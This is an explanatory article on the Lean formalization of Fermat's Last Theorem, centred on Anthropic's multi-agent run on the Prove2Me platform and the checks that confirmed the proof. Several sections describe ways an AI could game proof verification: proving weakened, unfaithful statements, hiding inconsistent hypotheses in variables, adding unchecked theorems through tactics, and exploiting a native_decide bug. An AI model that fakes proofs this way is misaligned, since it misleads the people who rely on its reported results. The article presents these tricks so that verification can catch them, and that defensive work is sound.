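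Buzzard wanted to test what Lean can do, to extend it with material from the Langlands program (the conjectures connecting number theory with analysis, to which Wiles's result belongs), and to let readers explore the proof interactively. Hardly anyone doubts the theorem, but part of him also wanted to check that everything was in order. Besides the reduction, he promised the EPSRC additions to Mathlib covering basic objects of modern number theory and a "dynamic document" for exploring the modern proof.

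The project's central document is a blueprint, a proof written in ordinary mathematical language and broken into small steps, with a graph showing which steps depend on which. Contributors can pick a step and formalize it, and anyone can see how much is left. Most blueprints build up to the main theorem, but Buzzard planned to start with Fermat's Last Theorem and reduce it to two simpler statements: Mazur's theorem, which the project assumes, and Wiles's theorem, which it has to prove. Later chapters break Wiles's theorem down further. Buzzard would like readers to be able to open and close each node of the graph, so they can see the proof in as much detail as they want.

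Definitions and results of general use go from the project into Mathlib, where human reviewers must approve every change. The process is slow, and the definition of a Riemannian manifold, for example, took many months of thought, experiment and review. In early September 2026, around 3,000 proposed changes were open and Mathlib did not accept reviews by AI, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

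Submitting code to Mathlib still has a practical benefit, because code inside the library gets repaired as the library changes. Old code isn't guaranteed to work with new versions of Lean or Mathlib, so code outside the library breaks unless its owners keep it up to date. The Perfectoid Project, an earlier formalization of some advanced geometry, is stuck on a very old version of Mathlib, and Best and colleagues considered updating it nearly impossible. They submitted their own work as they went, and Mathlib has accepted more than 200 changes from it.

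Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with several others on a proof that a certain space of automorphic forms (a broad generalization of modular forms) has finite dimension. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so under the terms of the project he could have assumed it. He proved it because he wanted the objects involved to be in Mathlib. By April 2026 the proof contained no `sorry`, and the main definitions were being added to the library.

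In 2026 Buzzard turned to the argument itself and gave eleven lectures on the proposed route. By April he had reduced the theorem, on paper, to results from the 1980s and one modularity lifting theorem, the kind of statement that takes up most of Wiles's paper. He or his doctoral student Andrew Yang would then start on the formal proof of that theorem, on which Yang had already made some progress. Buzzard expected to have a good blueprint by the end of the year, with a fair amount of formalization still to do. He was confident of completing the reduction by 2029 but did not see how to formalize the whole proof by then.

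### What machines could formalize by the summer of 2026

When Buzzard wrote his grant application, ChatGPT was only beginning to write Python. By early 2026, AI agents could formalize long texts. In January, Josef Urban reported that a single coding agent had formalized parts of a standard topology textbook in about 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues list this as a Lean project, but *Autoformalization using Megalodon* (Chow, 2026) notes that Urban used another proof assistant, Megalodon.

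Several larger results followed in March, and Buzzard described them in his April talk. The company Math Inc formalized the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, apparently in one week and 200,000 lines. Archon, a group in Beijing, spent four days and $2,000 formalizing two research-level lemmas whose proofs an AI had written.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a project. The researchers' system formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. About 30,000 agents, all running Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean in a week. They formalized all 340 theorems and definitions that the researchers had set as targets. The project cost around $100,000, or about $300 per target, and the researchers estimate that a human team's salaries would have cost at least as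 much.

The researchers organized the agents much like a team of programmers:

- Sketcher agents each took a section of the book, such as a chapter, and wrote its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
- Prover agents filled in the proofs. If a statement looked wrong or a lemma was missing, they could fix it or report it.
- Reviewer agents examined every change before it entered the shared code. One review compared the statements with the book and another looked at the quality of the code.

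A change was added to the library only if it passed both reviews and the whole library still compiled. The agents communicated through short text files in a shared folder, each describing a problem that needed attention. Other agents checked progress on the 340 targets to keep the team from getting sidetracked.

The agents produced a lot of unnecessary material, which they cleaned up only after the researchers changed their instructions. All changes had to pass through a single queue, and some waited so long that they no longer fitted the current code. The researchers restarted the system several times because of such performance problems.

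These systems wrote more than a hundred times as many lines per week as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. This comparison overstates their advantage, because people work to make their code short and reusable, and because the machines' targets were easier in one respect. Buzzard pointed out in April that every definition in the recent successes was either already in Mathlib or easy to write down. Gloeckle and colleagues, for example, chose the combinatorics textbook partly because everything in it was accessible from Mathlib.

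Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem requires objects such as Shimura varieties, which generalize modular curves and which Mathlib lacked. Buzzard had asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, another generalization that his proof uses. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, but by then he thought writing the definition himself would have been easier. He challenged the field to formalize Mazur's theorem and to define certain higher-dimensional relatives of modular curves. He noted that some enthusiasts would say all of Fermat's Last Theorem would be formalized within a year.

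His view changed in June. In May an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, with an argument that relied on a deep theorem of number theory. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument, but it assumed the deep theorem rather than proving it. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and requires large parts of global class field theory.

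On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof with no assumptions. Under his direction, the company's model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Mathlib had 2.3 million lines after nine years. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a Xena post from July, Buzzard recalls that formalizing global class field theory had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. He had run a summer school on class field theory that year, and by the following summer people had nearly finished formalizing the easier, local half. He found some of Sol's code horrible and some decent, but it proved the hard theorems.

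By then the Imperial project was also trying out such tools. In July Buzzard held a workshop in London, funded by the company Logos Research, to see whether AI could formalize some of the results the project needed. One of these was the theory of finite flat group schemes, which makes precise the "finite flat" condition on the Frey curve's representation. Buzzard had two language models write an exposition from classic papers and passed it to Logos the day before the workshop. On the first day, Logos reported that its tool had found a counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read it.

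### Proved, but not what the book says

An agent that cannot prove a statement from a book may, deliberately or not, write an easier one and prove that instead. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare several machine-made formalizations with their sources, including the combinatorics textbook of Gloeckle and colleagues. They found three recurring problems: some theorems were missing parts of the original, some had extra hypotheses, and others covered only a restricted range of some parameter. Theorems with these problems still compile. In another audit, which Chen and colleagues cite, only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

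Those figures are somewhat uncertain because it is difficult to automate judging whether a Lean statement matches a sentence in a book. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 problems from a graduate algebra textbook. They could largely automate the translation into Lean, but checking it against the book remained the most laborious step and needed careful human oversight. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which describes a similar project on probability theory, supplements Lean's own check with a separate review for such mismatches.

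Checking a formalization takes much less work when only the final statement matters, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. In July, Buzzard received a 1,076-line Lean file, written by an AI, with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. He confirmed it in less than five minutes because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

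## August 2026: the first complete formalization, in eleven days

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization, set out to see whether Claude could make some progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic's September announcement, the agents had some success at first, then quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab Peng belongs to, adds that the agents also duplicated one another's work.

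These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, or eight times the length of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, so the eleven-day figure leaves out a fair amount of earlier work.

The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that his group and collaborators had designed for formalizing mathematics. The Next Web concluded that the platform was the only thing that had changed between failure and success. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make that claim. It doesn't name the model used in the failed attempts, and the later agents could also draw on the earlier code. Chen and colleagues, who built Prove2Me, caution that smaller projects on the platform had both newer models and a better harness than earlier projects elsewhere, and that nobody had yet compared harnesses using the same model.

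### How Prove2Me divides the work

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious way to divide up a large proof fails. That approach is to write an outline with `sorry` in place of the proofs, put the files in a common folder and let the agents fill the gaps. First, whenever one file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Second, agents who edit the same files make conflicting changes, which someone has to review and merge. The agents that formalized the combinatorics textbook worked this way and ended up waiting in a single queue.

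Prove2Me keeps each theorem on a separate card and stores the statement apart from the proof. A card contains a plain-language description of the theorem, a list of the definitions and libraries it needs, and the statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`. The platform accepts the card if it compiles, and nobody can edit it after that.

To prove the theorem, an agent submits a file containing a theorem called `solution` with exactly the same statement. The platform compiles the file, compares the two statements, and rejects the proof if it contains a `sorry` or a new axiom.

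The proof may import other cards, including ones not yet proved. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. It shows that the theorem follows from the imported statements, and each unproved statement becomes a separate task. An agent can work on one of these tasks without downloading or compiling the parent theorem. When all the imported statements have proofs, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved. It then does the same for any theorem whose last unproved import was the parent, and so on upwards.

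The cards and the imports between them form the dependency graph. An agent can query the graph for statements that are still open and ready to work on, so it does not have to remember the project's history or reconstruct it from other agents' notes. Any agent can also split a hard statement into smaller ones, which appear in the graph for others to take.

Each proof compiles against only the statements of its children (the cards it imports), so a long or missing proof of a child doesn't slow down work on the parent. Martin and colleagues point out that separate files also let many agents work in parallel without editing the same code.

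The plain-language descriptions let agents search the platform for a suitable existing statement before posting a new one. Agents should do this because otherwise two of them might formalize the same lemma in slightly different ways, and theorems built on one version couldn't use the other. Anthropic credits this search with simplifying the route through the proof.

Prove2Me was still new in August. Contributors had used it to complete several projects between mid-June and the end of July. The largest was a formalization of a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty), for which six agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was more than 80 times as long.

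### A false lemma and its repair

A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the goal is to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. The card's Lean statement might look like this, where `∣` means "divides":

```lean
theorem six_divides : ∀ n : ℕ, 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
```

An agent decides to prove divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately and then combine the two. It posts three new cards:

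```lean
theorem two_divides : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
theorem three_divides : ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
theorem product_divides : ∀ a b m : ℕ, a ∣ m → b ∣ m → a * b ∣ m := by sorry
```

The card `product_divides` states that if a and b both divide m, then so does their product. With these three statements available, the original theorem takes one step. Leaving out the import lines, the proof-sketch is:

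```lean
theorem solution : ∀ n : ℕ, 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) :=
  fun n => product_divides 2 3 _ (two_divides n) (three_divides n)
```

The sketch applies `product_divides` with a = 2 and b = 3. The underscore leaves Lean to infer m. Lean calculates that 2 × 3 is 6, so the types match and the platform accepts the sketch. The three new cards are now open.

Other agents work on them and soon prove `two_divides` and `three_divides`, because any two consecutive numbers include an even one and any three include a multiple of 3. The agent working on `product_divides` can't prove it, because the statement is false. If a, b and m are all 2, then a and b both divide m, but their product, 4, does not.

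Prove2Me accepts disproofs as well as proofs. A disproof is a theorem called `solution` that states the opposite of the card:

```lean
theorem solution : ¬ ∀ a b m : ℕ, a ∣ m → b ∣ m → a * b ∣ m :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2 2 2 (by decide) (by decide)) (by decide)
```

Here `h` is the supposed proof of the false statement. Applied to 2, 2 and 2, it would show that 4 divides 2. The last `decide` makes Lean check by calculation that 4 does not divide 2.

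The sketch for `six_divides` still compiles. It correctly shows that the theorem follows from three statements, but one of them is false, so the platform will never mark the theorem as proved based on this sketch. A false lemma can therefore waste the agents' time without making the final proof wrong.

Nobody can edit the faulty card, so the agent posts a corrected one, which adds the condition that a and b have no common factor:

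```lean
theorem coprime_product_divides :
  ∀ a b m : ℕ, Nat.Coprime a b → a ∣ m → b ∣ m → a * b ∣ m := by sorry
```

It then submits a new sketch that uses this card and includes a short calculation showing that 2 and 3 have no common factor. The proofs of the other two lemmas remain valid. As soon as someone proves the corrected lemma, the platform marks `six_divides` as proved.

Chen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Some agents were formalizing the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. In the form they used, any set of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. One agent's sketch relied on a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, which another agent disproved. The statement lacked a boundary condition, so the first agent posted a corrected version, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which completed that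 branch of the proof.

### From 7 to 17 August

The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026. Later that day, the card for Fermat's Last Theorem went to the top of the graph. The technical report that Anthropic published with the proof gives a timeline, with all times in US Eastern Time. These are the main results as the agents completed them:

| Date | Day | Result |
|---|---|---|
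| 7 August | 1 | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes |
| 8 August | 2 | The switch between the primes 3 and 5; Mazur's torsion theorem for points of order 19 |
| 11 August | 5 | The case of Mazur's theorem needed for the Frey curve |
| 14 August | 8 | The central level-switching step in Ribet's argument |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | 11 | The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem needed for the prime 3 |
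| 17 August, 10:00 pm | 11 | Ribet's level lowering, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. The report's graph of progress counts only theorems that the final theorem depends on. It dips on the seventh day because the agents had rearranged the dependencies, not because any work was lost.

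The last row of the table contains three major results because a theorem stays open on the platform until every statement beneath it in the graph is proved. The agents had finished many pieces of Ribet's theorem and of the modularity lifting argument days earlier. On 15 August, for example, they had all sixteen steps of a result called the Eichler–Shimura congruence in place, but these still depended on one unproved foundational statement. When the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement at 10:00 pm on 17 August, everything above it closed within seconds.

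Thirty-nine seconds later, an agent found that nothing under the final theorem was still open and began checking the theorem's status every ten seconds. Four other agents also looked up the status over the next minute. At 10:25 pm, a person on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that until someone had rechecked the whole proof outside the platform, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each card separately but had never compiled the whole proof. The team began the recheck the next morning.

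### The agents' estimates

The agents kept a shared plan with estimates of how long the remaining parts would take, and many of these were far too long. On the morning of 11 August, the plan gave "1–3 weeks" for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. At about 3:30 pm, the agents cut this to between a few days and a week. They finished the argument at about 9:40 that evening.

On 16 August, an agent took over a step in the Langlands–Tunnell argument that another agent had estimated would take weeks. It received the step at noon, and the platform accepted its 7,300-line proof two hours and sixteen minutes later, on the first try. The agent wrote in its update that it had already done most of the hard mathematics without noticing, because a proof it had written that Friday contained the necessary representation theory "in disguise". Another agent's proof that depended on this result was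 completed four minutes after the platform accepted it.

Similarly, an agent that evening expected to need a fairly long proof that the coefficients of certain series are integral. A reviewer suggested that this would follow in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform and a construction from that afternoon. The agent looked up the lemmas and agreed.

Ribet's theorem was the largest overestimate. On 10 August, the plan still rated it at months, and the agents completed it a week later.

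Some time estimates were too short. One agent had expected a lemma to take a few days, but late on 10 August another agent found that its proof needed Ribet's theorem. By the plan's estimates, the lemma would then have taken months. The second agent tried to avoid the theorem by using the exponent of 2 in the Frey curve's discriminant. This worked for the Frey curve but did not prove the lemma, which covered all semistable curves.

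These figures are the agents' own guesses and are a poor guide to how long the work would have taken people, but they suggest that the agents often misjudged how much of a step they had already proved. Both shortcuts on 16 August came from connecting a problem with earlier work.

### Mistakes that the agents caught

In the invented example above, an agent discovers that the lemma is false by trying to prove it. This can take a long time when the lemma is about the geometry of modular curves, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it.

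Some of these checks are easy to follow. The torsion theorem for order 19 depends on knowing all the rational points on the curve

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

While reviewing the statements for this case, an agent confirmed by hand that (5, 9) and (5, −10) are on the curve. For x = 5 the right-hand side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, and 9² + 9 and (−10)² − 10 are also 90. These and the point at infinity are the only rational points, which the agent didn't prove but cited the mathematician John Cremona for.

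In the early hours of 9 August, one agent corrected another's plan for a proof about modular functions. The plan assumed that each function in a certain collection could be written as a power series in q whose coefficients have bounded denominators, meaning that one whole number could clear all the fractions in the series. A counterexample is 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime and j is a standard modular function whose series begins with 1/q. If you keep only this leading term of j, you get

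q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − ⋯,

and the denominators grow without limit. The remaining terms of j do not change this. The agent that had written the plan checked the objection, accepted it and dropped its method, while noting that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

A false statement could hold up a whole branch of the graph. The agents found one at 10:10 am on 15 August, corrected it, and had proved everything in that branch by 12:54 pm.

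Reviewers also made mistakes. On the morning of 17 August, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. Another reviewer had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about in general terms. It found the counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

Another such case came at 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the end of the run. It concerned maps into an abelian scheme, a higher-dimensional relative of an elliptic curve whose points can also be added. While reviewing a lemma, an agent had accepted the claim that if two maps F and G become equal after multiplication by a number r, then F and G are equal. This can fail, much as 3 and 9 are different hours on a twelve-hour clock but both give 6 when doubled. If G is F plus a fixed nonzero point that gives zero when multiplied by r, the two maps differ but become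 equal after the multiplication.

The step would have been valid for maps that respect addition, but the lemma also allowed maps that do not. After another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction. Earlier that day, an agent had made a similar mistake about cancelling a multiplication in its own work and noticed it immediately.

Lean would not have accepted a proof of any of these false statements, so the reviews mainly saved time. Claude selected most of the excerpts in the technical report, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them. The excerpts give a good idea of the kinds of mistakes the agents made, but not of how many false statements got past the reviewers.

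### Small exponents

The agents' version of Mazur's argument does not cover every prime exponent. It derives a contradiction from an element called the cuspidal class, whose order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. If the numerator is 1, the class is zero and there is no contradiction. The first few cases are:

| p | (p − 1)/12 | Order of the class | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
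| 5 | 1/3 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5 | Yes |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 17 | 4/3 | 4 | Yes |

For every prime above 13, the numerator is greater than 1, because p − 1 is then larger than 12 and cannot divide it.

In his Xena post, Buzzard gives the range as p ≥ 17 and leaves the smaller primes to the formalization for regular primes by Best and colleagues. But in a passage about an agent's notes from 12 August, the technical report says that Mazur's argument also covers p = 11 and that the smaller primes need separate arguments.

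The two accounts differ only on 11, and the theorem holds for 11 either way because 11 is a regular prime. The report's wording also leaves out 13, which is larger than 11 but still needs a separate argument. The report doesn't give the separate arguments, but it lists the regular-primes project among those the proof builds on, which fits Buzzard's explanation.

The agents did not have to do any new work for exponents that are not odd primes. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the blueprint they followed for the opening of the proof, notes that Mathlib already contains the reduction from a general exponent to an odd prime.

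### What people contributed

The only Lean code people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal theorem. According to the technical report, they also wrote no mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The September announcement quotes two of Peng's instructions. One was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which refers to an object attached to a modular curve that the agents needed to construct. The other was to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

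Such remarks required some mathematical judgment, since Peng had to know which parts of the proof were holding up the others. Anthropic's descriptions of the run differ slightly in emphasis. In September, the company wrote that Claude had worked "largely autonomously". In November, when it wanted to show what agents could do without such help, Martin and colleagues wrote that the August run had relied on a researcher's direction.

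The report mentions one human comment that went further into the mathematics. A reviewer observed that the agents had not used Mazur's 1978 argument, which people usually cite for the Frey curve. An agent reread the proof on 12 August and agreed that it followed Mazur's 1977 paper instead. The agents had finished that part of the proof about five hours earlier, so the comment did not help them write it.

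The agents also built on a lot of earlier human work. Besides Mathlib, they used the Imperial project and the regular-primes project, and adapted 106 files from the two. Their code for deformation rings and for the patching argument of Taylor and Wiles came partly from the Imperial project. The adapted files are a very small share of the about 60,000 in the published proof, but the number of files is a poor measure of how much effort they saved.

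### The size of the run

Dozens of agents took part, all running a general-purpose internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They worked in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and connected to Prove2Me.

The final theorem depends on 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, so fewer than 3% went unused. The proofs of these theorems contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, an average of 18 per theorem. The whole proof has about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate.

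The run used roughly six billion output tokens, or around 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The Next Web calculated that these would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million. The figure is only a rough guide, because Anthropic ran its own model and did not pay that price. Buzzard had wondered whether the company spent more than his £1 million grant. This estimate is lower, but it leaves out the failed attempts, the computers that compiled the proof and the researchers' time.

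## September 2026: how the proof was checked and received

When the run ended on the evening of 17 August, Prove2Me listed Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. Anthropic published the proof on 4 September, after a series of checks, each covering something the earlier ones had not.

### Why "proved" was not the end

Prove2Me compiles each proof against stubs of the cards it imports. These stubs end in `sorry`, so an accepted proof shows only that its theorem follows from those on the imported cards. The platform's database, not Lean's kernel, combined about 30,000 such results to produce the mark on the final theorem.

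An invented pair of cards shows how this could go wrong:

```lean
theorem card_a : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem card_b : 5 = 2 + 2 := by sorry
```

Each statement is the other with its two sides swapped, which is what `.symm` does to an equation. An agent could therefore submit one proof for each card:

```lean
theorem solution : 2 + 2 = 5 := card_b.symm   -- for card_a, importing card_b
theorem solution : 5 = 2 + 2 := card_a.symm   -- for card_b, importing card_a
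```

Both proofs compile, although 2 + 2 = 5 is false. The platform should never mark these cards as proved, because each depends on the other being proved first. But if its bookkeeping had a bug, it could accept a circular proof like this somewhere among 30,000 cards.

In a message Anthropic later published, an agent told the team that evening what a recheck had to cover. Someone had to download every card again and recompile it outside the platform. Each proof's type had to match its card, and the proof could depend only on the three standard axioms and the cards it openly imported. The imports could not be circular, and every chain of imports had to end in a card that imported no others.

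The next morning, the team rechecked all 29,511 cards in the final proof. The check would have exposed any circular reasoning, undeclared assumption or proof filed under the wrong statement.

### One build with three axioms

On 19 August the team compiled everything again, this time as a single Lean project. In such a build, each theorem imports the actual proofs of the theorems it uses instead of stubs. Lean also refuses to build files that import each other in a circle.

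The agent had expected this step to take about a week, because the files contained a lot of duplicate material and one Lean environment can't hold two theorems with the same name. The team had a working build a day after the first recheck.

The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. A `sorry` left anywhere in the proof, or an axiom an agent added to get past a hard step, would have counted as an extra axiom and stopped the build. Nobody could run this test on the separate cards because each card treated its imports as assumptions.

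The same build derives Mathlib's own `FermatLastTheorem` from the agents' theorem, which guards against a misstated goal. The goal statement, written by people on the team, requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, while Mathlib's requires them to be nonzero. These conditions are equivalent for natural numbers, so the derivation is short. If the agents' theorem had left out some of the exponents, the derivation would have failed.

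### Comparator

An ordinary build still places some trust in the code it compiles. Lean users can write their own tactics, which are programs that run during the build, and such a program can add a theorem that the kernel has never checked. Buzzard gave an example in a discussion on the Lean community's forum, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023):

```lean
theorem foo : False := falso
```

`False` is Lean's name for a contradiction, so it should be impossible to prove. Yet `#print axioms` reported that `foo`, an apparent proof of `False`, depended on no axioms. Buzzard asked what would happen if he finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of cheating in this way.

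The remedy is to run every declaration in the finished proof through the kernel again. Lean's reference manual describes a simple tool for this, lean4checker, which catches theorems that a tactic has added without a kernel check. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. However, lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the compiled files it reads, so a deliberately malformed file might make it accept an invalid proof.

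Comparator is stricter, and it also compares the theorem's statement with the one in a trusted file. It needs `landrun` to provide the sandbox and `lean4export` to export the proof for the replay, according to its official page, Lean's *Comparator*. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms states that it accepts only proofs whose axioms are all on a permitted list.

Anthropic ran comparator on the released files. The trusted file imported only Mathlib, so nothing the agents wrote could change the meaning of its statement. Comparator confirmed that the statements matched and that the proof used no further axioms, and it replayed the whole proof through the kernel from scratch.

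Comparing statements by machine may seem excessive for a theorem that fits on one line, but a line of Lean can depend on what comes before it. Jason Rute, a participant in another forum discussion, warned in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that an AI could make a bad proof look believable just by putting inconsistent variables in front of the theorem. Here is a small example of the trick:

```lean
variable (h : 1 = 2)
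include h
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := absurd h (by decide)
```

The first two lines add the hypothesis 1 = 2 to the theorem in the last line. Lean has therefore checked "if 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 = 5", which is true, although the last line alone looks like a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. The proof needs no unusual axioms, and the kernel rightly accepts it. Comparator would reject it because its type differs from that of the plain statement 2 + 2 = 5.

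When Rute wrote this in December 2025, he thought comparator was at best in beta and didn't know whether anyone used it. Eight months later, Anthropic used it to check what the company calls the largest Lean proof ever constructed.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and Lean's kernel is correct. The user also must not have compiled the submitted proof on the same machine beforehand, because a malicious proof could have altered the trusted file. Anthropic's technical report doesn't say whether the company used a fresh machine.

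### A second kernel

To cover that last assumption, Anthropic also ran nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's kernel written in Rust. Nanoda accepted every declaration in the proof.

The check with nanoda would have caught a proof that relied on a bug in Lean's own kernel, unless nanoda had the same bug. Anthropic had to modify nanoda slightly to make it fast enough. It has published the changes and says they don't alter the type-checking rules.

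### Buzzard's own check

Anthropic's staff carried out all of these checks themselves. Buzzard's was the first outside check that either he or Anthropic reported. Anthropic's email reached him at a music festival in Wales, where he had very poor reception. It was titled "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem" and came from someone he had never heard of, so he took the sender for a crank. He learned of his mistake a week later, while going through nearly 1,000 unread emails.

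In his Xena post, Buzzard reports that he compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and that "it checks out". His check would have exposed a false report by Anthropic, or a difference between the files the company checked and those it gave him. Anthropic had given him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, so his check was not entirely independent of the company. But the code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

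Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web reports that he asked an AI agent to flag every line in the repository that was not part of a definition or a proof. It flagged about 100 lines, which he read himself. They defined a tactic that the agents that wrote the proof had used for convenience.

He concluded that the agents were extremely unlikely to have completed the proof with a hack, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs. This is good evidence of a different kind from the automated checks. An agent that had proved a contradiction in Lean could have derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in one step, without needing thousands of theorems about modular curves.

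### A false proof that fits in the margin

On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published an example of such a hack. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of code that appear to prove the theorem, with Lean's blue checkmarks beside them.

The trick depends on the two ways Lean can do a calculation. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself, which can be slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The two methods should always agree.

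Trail of Bits found a case in which the compiled code of a Lean function didn't match the function's logical definition. The function, `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, returns a piece of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

Trail of Bits chose the string "a truly marvelous proof". Ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation proved that the same piece was "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction one can prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

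The company came across the bug while experimenting with code review using the language model GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug, including those Anthropic used for the Fermat proof, which the team had moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. The agents could in principle have used the same trick, but the checks would have caught it. Trail of Bits shows that `#print axioms` lists a fourth axiom for the false proof, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the standard three.

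This fourth axiom is the answer from the compiled code. According to Lean's reference manual, `_native` in an axiom's name means the proof used native evaluation. Anthropic's build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the standard three, so it would have rejected this proof. Comparator would have rejected it too, because the axiom was not on the permitted list.

An agent could try to hide the fourth axiom by tampering with Lean's records, as in Buzzard's `falso` example. The proof would then fail the kernel replay, because the kernel would not accept the false equation without the axiom. The checks therefore rule out the Trail of Bits trick for the August proof.

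According to The Next Web, Buzzard said that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness issues in the version Anthropic used. Trail of Bits points out that the new bug affects the compiled code and not the kernel, so it does not contradict that finding.

In a December 2025 forum discussion, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked why Lean includes `native_decide` (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Henrik Böving answered that it lets people run calculations they have programmed themselves at full speed, and that it is safe as long as nobody else can add code to the calculation. Kim Morrison added that `#print axioms` shows when a proof uses it and that Mathlib does not allow it.

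### What the code is like

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial project's human-written code and to explain what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Most of the figures below come from Claude's answer, which Anthropic published. Claude was assessing its own work, but most of the figures are counts from public files, and few of them reflect well on the proof.

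The proof consists of 60,474 files, or about two for each theorem, which fits Prove2Me's practice of storing statements and proofs separately. Before publication, the team removed all of the agents' comments, which mixed mathematical notes with remarks about the state of the project. Many of the smaller lemmas have machine-generated names, which makes the proofs hard to follow.

About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat another one word for word.

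This is a drawback of the design that let so many agents work at once. An agent could import a theorem that had its own card, but smaller lemmas were local to their files, so an agent that needed one elsewhere usually had to prove it again or copy it.

#### Special cases

The agents proved the famous theorems only in the cases they needed, so, according to the project's documentation, nobody should cite these results as formalizations of the general theorems.

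Some of the definitions are also narrower than those in textbooks. The equations y² = x³ − x and y² = x³ + 3x² + 2x describe the same elliptic curve, moved one unit to the left. In textbooks, being modular or semistable is a property of the curve, but the agents' code defines it for one chosen equation, so applying a result to the other equation first requires showing that it carries over.

None of this weakens the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since these definitions do not appear in the final statement.

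#### Upkeep

A complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard says this is nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes. Even on that machine, he found Lean sluggish when he moved from file to file. Anthropic also gave him web pages generated from the code, and he found these easier to explore.

The build takes a long time partly because many of the proofs need a lot of computation. Lean measures computation in units called heartbeats and gives up on a declaration that exceeds its limit. Anthropic set the project's default limit to 20 times Lean's own, and about 11,700 files also set their own limits. Some of these limits are 2,000 times Lean's default, and some files have no limit. Mathlib has only five lines that change the limit in this way, and each applies to a single declaration.

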